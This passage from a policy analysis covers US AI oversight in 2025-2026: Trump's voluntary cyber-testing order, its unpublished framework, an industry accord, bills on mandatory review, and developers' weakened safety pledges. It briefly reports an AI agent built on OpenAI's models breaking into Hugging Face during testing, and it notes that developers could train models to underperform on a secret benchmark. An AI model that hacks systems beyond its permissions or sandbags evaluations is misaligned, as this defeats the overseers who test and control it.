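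Accounts differ on who changed Trump's mind. SiliconANGLE mentioned several technology executives, while *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, named David Sacks, his former AI adviser. They may all have objected to the draft's timeline. The draft was already voluntary, but it gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and industry representatives argued that this would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

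Trump signed the order without a ceremony twelve days later, with the 90 days cut to 30. Most reports called it scaled back, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text, which is under 1,200 words, nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. Both descriptions can be right, because the shorter period is a small change to the text but matters a great deal to a company planning a release. Sacks called it "a game changer" that would let developers comply without delaying releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

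### How the order works

Section 3 of the order, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the procedure:

1. The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
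2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". The director has to consult several other officials, including the president's science adviser.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk apply to this access.
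5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

This is close to what Anthropic had done with Mythos, but with an extra stage for the government at the start. Under the order's text, the 30 days end when partners get the model, although several press accounts say they end at the public release. If a developer planned to supply partners on 1 October and the public on 1 December, agencies could start testing on 1 September, three months before the public release.

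The order doesn't specify what happens if the tests go badly. Officials can warn the developer, but section 3 gives them no power to delay the release. Its last clause prohibits using the section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

That clause applies only to section 3. Section 5 leaves federal agencies' existing legal powers in place, and the Trump administration used one of them the same month. The administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market until the company had worked with officials on their security, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

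A developer deciding whether to volunteer therefore knows that officials may have other ways to stop a release. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned that the voluntary procedures could become "de facto compliance expectations". By October, Conner (2026) was already calling them a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The June episode supports that view, but it is only one case and involved a company already in dispute with the administration. OpenAI and Google also worked with the government before releasing models in July, and Forlini reported no block on either.

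The dispute with Anthropic also explains why people who liked parts of the order told CyberScoop they worried about how officials would use it. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, said he would watch for attempts to use testing to make companies change their products or terms of service for partisan reasons. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the lack of compulsory licensing but feared that officials might punish companies arbitrarily.

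### Comparison with Executive Order 14110

| | Executive Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory reports, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary access |
| Risks covered | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and evasion of human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for mainly biological data), or a computing cluster above 10^20 operations per second | The NSA's decision, based on a classified benchmark |
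| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and the results of safety tests | The model itself, for up to 30 days before partners get it |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| What is public | The thresholds and the subjects of the reports, but not the reports | The order, but not the benchmark, the threshold or the framework for access |
| How it can end | Any later president can revoke it, as Trump did | Any later president can revoke it, and any developer can stop taking part |

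Trump's order gives the government more in one respect, because an agency with access to a model can run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's. Under Biden, the government had such access only through the US AI Safety Institute's testing agreements.

The new trigger is also more closely tied to the danger, because a benchmark directly measures what a model can do, while computing power is only a rough guide. But a developer can calculate computing power before training starts and compare it with a public threshold to see whether its model is covered. Under the new order, the developer has to ask the government, and outsiders can't check the answer.

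Sacks said the administration had agreed to cover only models that are a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not incremental new versions. This is his account of private discussions, and the condition isn't in the order. If the NSA applies it, a developer could reach the same capability through several small upgrades, none of which would be covered.

The biggest loss is that Trump's order covers a narrower range of risks than Biden's. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes this as a shift from AI safety to AI security. A cyber benchmark tests whether a model can break into a computer system, but not whether it would do so without being told to, which became a pressing question after the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July.

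The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that the voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the NSA defines covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the problems. Trump provided no new money. The order also calls for a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies would share what they learn about software flaws and coordinate repairs, but the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it for 2027.

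### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House kept it private. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the order does not classify the framework, which should contain the rules for handling a developer's model and choosing trusted partners. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

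Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft of the framework. On 4 August officials reviewed it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that even the leading developers had not seen the framework's details before that meeting, so the draft they had commented on was presumably incomplete or had changed.

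Reports also conflict on how the meeting ended. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) said the companies had agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreements. The companies may have agreed privately, in which case nobody outside the meeting could hold them to the agreement.

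Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and foreign intelligence services could learn which abilities worry American officials. Neither reason applies to the rules on how long agencies keep a model or who else sees it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling", according to Forlini.

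The secrecy also favours large companies, because small developers can't plan for a procedure they haven't read. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive". His statement is evidence that a major developer took part, but "productive" is OpenAI's own judgment, and the statement doesn't show whether the company changed anything as a result.

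In mid-October the framework was still unpublished. Conner asked whether it would prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to the UK, whose testers depend on American companies for access.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, the day he ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Trump signed a one-page accord with the leaders of six companies. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies promised four layers of control, which the law firm Crowell & Moring described in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026):

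- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the team and the auditor

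The accord covers more of the dangers in Biden's order than Executive Order 14409 does, and its promise about unintended access addresses the kind of break-in the companies disclosed in July. But the government doesn't do the checking, and Trump called the arrangement "self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

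According to Crowell & Moring, Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. The Trump administration had therefore returned to an approach the Biden administration used before issuing any order. The signatories of the new accord say only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

The accord could still have some legal effect. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter argued that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. Someone suing a developer for negligence might ask why it had no external auditor when its main competitors did. The companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards also creates an antitrust risk. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over their alleged coordination to slow AI development.

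On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January as well. In January, outsiders can at least ask each company who its auditor is, although they may not get to see the audit.

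On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force and that its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Crowell & Moring also listed the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies, among the force's leaders.

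The Force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due in the first half of February 2027. The Force also told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This tone is firmer than the White House's in June, but the Force's known tasks are to coordinate and to write a report, and neither gives it power to punish a company that doesn't report an incident.

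### The bills on mandatory review

On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make the voluntary review mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and before the release of any substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

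The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check a model for serious cyber capabilities and for the ability to help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. Neither president's order gave officials that power over releases. If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from slow reviews, but it would also let a future administration weaken the law by giving the NSA too few testers.

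The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give the Department of Homeland Security power to slow down or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. They proposed it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing power to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and could pay up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

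The bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. It applies to systems a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

Two other proposals show how far apart members of Congress are. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, includes internal risk management and independent evaluation, but as introduced it would also stop states from adding their own duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause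 and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

The November elections improved the prospects for some of these ideas. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

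But Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. With every member voting, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators. The current bills also lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants to pass his before then.

### Explanations for the return to testing

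Warner said in June that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He was partly right. Both presidents wanted early warning of dangerous models, which suggests that Biden's order met a real need. But Trump didn't bring back the compulsory reports he had ended, and his order more closely resembles the institute's testing agreements, which had continued throughout.

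The government also had a reason to want early access that had little to do with safety, since an agency that examines a new hacking model for dangers also learns how to use it. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry on making the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

New capabilities and incidents explain the timing better than any earlier pledge does. Trump, who had revoked Biden's order, signed his own about two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere became public in July, too late to have caused the June order, but Lieu's bill followed within days and the accord within three months. These events don't explain the order's terms, though. Mythos was already known when industry objected to the 90-day review, and those objections probably did more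 than the model's capabilities to shorten it to 30 days.

Issuing a new order was also easy because an executive order does not need Congress's approval. Trump signed one twelve days after refusing to, and a president can revoke it as easily as he revoked Biden's. The new order is weaker than Biden's because developers no longer have to report anything.

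## What did the reversals cost the governments that made them?

The four steps of 2025 had very few documented downsides for the two governments. Of the possible exit costs in the table below, only the procedural one is well documented for all four steps, and the procedures took almost no effort. Other attempts to undo AI rules were much harder. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, and the EU needed 250 days to postpone part of its AI Act.

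### The four steps of 2025

| Possible cost | Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | UK renaming | US renaming, June 2025 | Paris refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | One signature, with no vote or notice period; advisers then had to review earlier work | A minister's announcement and a written statement | A press release | None |
| Lawsuits | Unknown; the order gave outsiders no rights to enforce | Unknown; no statute fixed the name | Unknown; no statute fixed the name | Unknown; the text was not binding |
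| Legislature | No vote; other opposition unknown | No vote; Kyle explained the change to the Commons science committee | No vote; other opposition unknown | No vote; other opposition unknown |
| Public opinion | Effect unknown; Trump had campaigned on repeal | Effect unknown | Effect unknown | Effect unknown; a survey covers only technology experts |
| Allies | Unknown | Unknown; the UK later became coordinator of the network of institutes | Unknown; the US stayed in the network | Unknown; both governments endorsed the next declaration |
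| Industry | Some praise | No known loss of cooperation at the time | Both testing agreements continued, and three more followed | Anthropic's chief executive criticised the summit, not the refusal |
| Staff and expertise | Unknown | Technical staff increased | Departures before and after, in unknown numbers | No direct loss likely |

The reversals may have hurt the governments in ways that left no public record, such as a private complaint from a French diplomat or a specialist's decision not to apply for a government job.

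Lawsuits over the revocation itself had little chance, because Biden's order ended with a standard clause under which it created no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court. Someone could still have challenged an agency's later actions, for example if it dropped a regulation without following the proper procedure.

The Washington Times (2025) also quoted praise for the revocation from Bob Gourley, a former technology chief of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group that welcomed the limit on "presidential emergency powers", probably meaning Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. The critics IAPP quoted included Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a professor who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House. He had no vote in Congress or business investment that he could withhold in response.

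According to MacKenzie, when Lutnick renamed the US institute, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it had survived because lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public supported it. If Carson was right, closing the institute would have drawn more opposition to the administration than renaming it did.

Signing the Paris declaration might have hurt Britain more than refusing to. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, couldn't tell whether ministers objected to the text or wanted "to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. If it was the second, they accepted some criticism at home to avoid a dispute with Washington. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital thought the institutions and money that came out of the summit mattered far more than the declaration. Britain could work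 with those without signing.

The available polling provides little evidence of whether the reversals lost the governments public support. BCS, the professional body for IT in Britain, surveyed technology experts the year before the summit, and 88 per cent said it was important for the UK to lead on global ethical standards for AI and other high-stakes technologies. But these were specialists rather than the general public, and they answered before the refusal. The American exit poll of November 2026 did cover voters, but it combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose for local reasons, and it took place 21 months after the revocation. Pollsters would have to find out whether a reversal changed anyone's opinion of the government.

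Trump had also promised before the election to revoke Biden's order, so keeping it would have broken a promise. Labour faced more political risk because it had promised binding regulation. Renaming the institute did not break that promise, and any political penalty is more likely to come from the failure to introduce a bill.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

In June 2025, Republican senators tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. This would have been a different kind of reversal, with Congress overriding rules made by other governments. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, put the moratorium into Trump's tax and spending bill. The committee's text, published on 5 June, linked the ban to $500 million in broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

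The Senate can pass a budget bill of this kind by a simple majority, a low threshold for a statute, and Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. The moratorium also had powerful supporters. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) named the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks as supporters, and reported that the moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta.

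But state laws had defenders in both parties. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* listed legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), Republican opponents thought their states had valuable AI rules and did not want to put popular internet grants at risk.

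As a concession, Cruz agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to halve the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws. She had worried about its effect on laws that protect children online and consumers' privacy. She then abandoned the deal and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, proposed removing the moratorium altogether. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said senators couldn't "just run over good state consumer protection laws".

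The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the only senator to vote to keep the moratorium was Thom Tillis, a Republican who had just announced he would not seek re-election.

The 99 votes overstate the opposition because they include the vote of Cruz, who had supported the provision. After the compromise collapsed, supporters had little to gain by voting for something certain to lose. Even so, within 26 days of publishing their text, the sponsors had suffered a public defeat and gained nothing. By Reason's count, nearly 100 state AI laws stayed in force.

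### The European postponement

The EU's AI Act is a statute, so lawmakers needed another statute to postpone part of it. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a bill to delay them, called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had to approve the bill.

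- **26 March 2026.** Parliament adopts its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.
- **7 May.** Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reach a deal in the early hours.
- **2 June.** Two parliamentary committees approve the deal by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).
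- **16 June.** The full Parliament approves it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).
- **29 June.** The Council adopts it, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.
- **27 July.** The law enters into force, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the original deadline.

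The deadline put pressure on supporters of the delay, because the duties would have begun automatically if the delay had not passed in time. Lawmakers therefore separated the AI changes from a wider package on data protection and cybersecurity, which is still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Trump, by contrast, ended Biden's order in January 2025 with a single signature, and the process gave his opponents no chance to stop him.

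In return, Parliament also insisted on fixed dates for the postponed duties, which are now 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for another. The law was meant to relax the AI Act, but it also adds bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* linked the ban on intimate images to a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot.

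Support fell between March and June, mostly because abstentions rose from 23 to 174, while votes against rose only from 45 to 57. The totals don't show why so many members abstained, but the postponement was never close to defeat. Most of the eight months therefore went to procedure and negotiation, even though the EU was only delaying the duties.

### Legal form and defenders

Most executive orders outlast the president who signed them, even though a successor can legally revoke them. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) examined nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that presidents had never revoked 74 per cent of them. On average, an order had an 11 per cent chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. The risk was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. These averages include many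 orders that no successor cared about, so a prominent order that a candidate had promised to repeal was probably at greater risk. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) also found that the political climate affects how long orders last.

Lowande and Poznansky found that orders last longer when their results are hard to undo. In 2015 President Obama ordered local police forces to return some military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on the supply of equipment. In Michigan the recalled vehicles had gone to the National Guard, which blew them up in target practice. Biden's reporting requirement was easier to undo, because it worked only as long as officials kept asking for reports.

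Policies also last when they create supporters. Foster, in *Persistent unilateral action*, uses a mathematical model to explain why presidents' policies often lack them. A politician in the model starts with a preferred policy *p*, a point on a line from left to right, and lobbying moves it to:

*p* + *k*<sub>R</sub> − *k*<sub>L</sub>

Here *k*<sub>R</sub> and *k*<sub>L</sub> are the resources that a right-leaning and a left-leaning group spend on influence. A strong left-leaning group can persuade Congress to pass a law, while a weak one has to settle for executive action, which can move policy only a limited distance. When a hostile president and Congress take over, the weak group loses its policy because it is still weak, and it might have lost the policy even if Congress had made it law.

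The exception is a policy that strengthens its supporters. Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources on cannabis businesses that were legal under state law. Trump's attorney general withdrew the instructions in January 2018, but two years later there was no clear sign that prosecutions had resumed. By then the industry had grown and gained political influence. Foster accepts that statutes may also be inherently harder to reverse, and his model and single case study can't show how much each cause contributes.

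Biden's reporting requirement created few supporters of this kind. Developers gained little from filing reports, and the public it was meant to protect couldn't read them. Government testing created more supporters. Five developers eventually signed agreements with the US institute, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give the institute more money.

Research on government agencies finds that having a statute clearly helps them survive. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which politicians had closed 251, or 59 per cent, by the end of the period. An agency's risk of closure was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action, partly because Congress has to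 act to close them and partly because they can build support among the legislators who oversee and fund them.

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) later estimated the effect of a statute on how long an agency lasts, controlling for other protections such as fixed terms for the agency's leaders. The statute's coefficient on the logarithm of an agency's lifetime was 0.49, so a statutory agency would last *e*<sup>0.49</sup>, or about 1.6, times as long as a similar one without a statute.

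These figures apply only loosely to the US institute, because Lewis left out many small offices and research bodies and didn't count a name change as a closure. By his definition, the institute survived both renamings, even though the White House stopped it from publishing its assessments.

Both causes help explain why some reversals were harder than others, but the evidence doesn't show exactly how much each contributed. In the EU, a large majority wanted the delay but still needed eight months to get it, mainly because of legal form. In the Senate, the moratorium needed only a simple majority, but it failed because governors, attorneys general and senators from both parties defended state laws. Legal form mattered there too, because their offices gave them the means to do so.

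A statute would have made Biden's requirements much harder to remove. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes to get past opposition in the Senate, so Republicans would have needed at least seven Democrats to repeal the statute. But Biden would also have needed 60 votes to pass it, and the organised support that his order lacked. A British statute would offer less protection, because a government with a parliamentary majority can usually repeal one. Lewis makes the same point about two-party parliamentary systems.

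### Costs that came later

Some losses appeared only in 2026, when the White House wanted more information about new models. If Commerce had finished its reporting rule and kept collecting reports, officials could have had more than a year of regular information on training plans, computing clusters and security. They would also have had staff experienced in handling it. Trump's officials still had the legal authority to demand reports, but they had lost time and records because of the revocation.

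The testing center was also short of money and had no permanent head, so it had little capacity for its newly important role. The Associated Press contrasted it with the government's car-safety agency, which crash-tests vehicles, publishes the results and sets national standards.

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The named participants included the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security but not the center, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for an independent, industry-led body to oversee frontier AI. Such a body would need to set technical standards and evaluate models, which was already the center's job. The center still had some expertise and had published assessments of recent Chinese models such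 as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The renaming in June 2025 caused little of this, compared with the job cuts and the White House's later interventions. No statute establishes the center. Representative Jay Obernolte, a member of Trump's party, has called for Congress to make it a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

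## Did AI developers act differently once the commitments were gone?

Developers acted differently in some ways after January 2025, but there is little evidence that the reversals caused this. They gave government testers more access. Some released models with late or thin safety reports, and four of the largest developers weakened their promises to pause dangerous work.

Most of the commitments that applied to companies were still in place. Revoking Executive Order 14110 ended only companies' duty to report to the Department of Commerce. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that President Trump did not cancel the promises 16 companies had made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. The Seoul commitments also remained, so a company that behaved worse in 2025 was usually neglecting a promise that still stood.

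### Testing, safety reports and delays

Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that companies shared non-public information with the government. They found it for only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, because both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. By May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed similar agreements. On this measure, the companies did more after the revocation than before it, perhaps because they wanted the government's expertise or goodwill.

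The record on public reporting is worse. Developers usually describe a model's safety tests in a model card or system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without one. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

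That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. In a statement carried by TIME, Google said it was keeping them and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. If that is right, Google was cooperating with government testers on a model whose users had no safety report to read. Other companies also published little that spring. Nolan found Meta's model card for Llama 4 about as brief as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model".

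The timing of the three releases, all within three months of the revocation, is probably a coincidence. Biden's order had required private reports to the Commerce Department but never required companies to publish model cards. OpenAI had also published a report late while the order was in force, releasing GPT-4o in May 2024 and its system card in August. The accusation against Google is hard to prove because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing results after a release. The lawmakers partly conceded this by asking Google to define "deployment" and commit to a timetable.

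Companies seldom announce that they have delayed a model for safety reasons, so any count of delays would be unreliable. The best-known recent case, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026, came after the revocation. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks for as little as $50 each, which might explain the company's caution. Anthropic did not need a government commitment to see that danger or the potential damage to its reputation.

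The government also imposed delays of its own, for example through the June export controls on Anthropic's models. The Future of Life Institute says similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Revoking Biden's order had not changed the law behind the export controls.

### Companies' own safety policies

The deadline set in Seoul for publishing safety frameworks was the Paris summit, three weeks after the revocation in January. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs during those weeks, which suggests they had not just been waiting for the US government to drop the issue. By March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 companies with a published policy.

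Compliance was still patchy. Four more companies had joined the commitments since Seoul, and by November 2025 eight of the 20 had published nothing, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test just after the Paris deadline and found that most of the original 16 had not fully kept the promise.

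The frameworks also commit companies to fairly little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so the low scores aren't due only to the field being new. The scores measure only what companies wrote, and companies may do more or less than that.

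Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were working, and both made some promises weaker:

- **xAI.** In February 2025 it promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately of certain problems. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted documents and "may notify" the authorities.
- **Google DeepMind.** It had set one of its danger thresholds at a model that could, for example, double the 2020–2024 rate of progress in AI research. It dropped the number. It also allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.

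Anthropic made the most prominent change when it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. The change came in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. The earlier pledge was already conditional. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had reached the same point, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

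Anthropic explained its change publicly and at length, as the Seoul commitments required. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic therefore followed the agreed procedure better than the other two companies, but it gave up a more important promise.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they want the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. All three would pause only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, did so at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

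This retreat is hard to blame on the governments, because Anthropic had made the promise it gave up in 2026 without being asked. It published its first policy in September 2023, before Biden's order and before either summit. Companies did, however, have less reason to fear criticism from an administration that was itself attacking safety rules.

### Scores by year

Scores repeated over time should show a trend more clearly than individual cases. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the longest series. It scores developers on what they disclose about their training data, computing power, safety tests and users. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies on safety more broadly. The table lists both alongside the studies of the White House commitments and the safety frameworks.

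| Study | Sample and method | Evidence from before the revocation | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, 30 yes-or-no indicators, companies' own public documents | Average 53%, from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) | None |
| Wan and colleagues | 10 companies in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, on 100 indicators | Average 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024 | Average 41 in 2025, from 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM) |
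| Future of Life Institute | Expert grades for 6 companies in 2024, 8 in winter 2025 and 9 in summer 2026 | Anthropic C, the other five D+ or lower | C+ to D- in winter 2025, C+ to F in summer 2026 |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks, 65 weighted criteria | None | Median 18%, from 8% to 34% |

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments covers only the period before the revocation. It suggests that companies were already ignoring much of what they had promised. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their models' parameters from theft. All of them reported what their models could do, but doing so also advertises the models. The study used only public documents, so a company with good security would score badly if it didn't publish the details.

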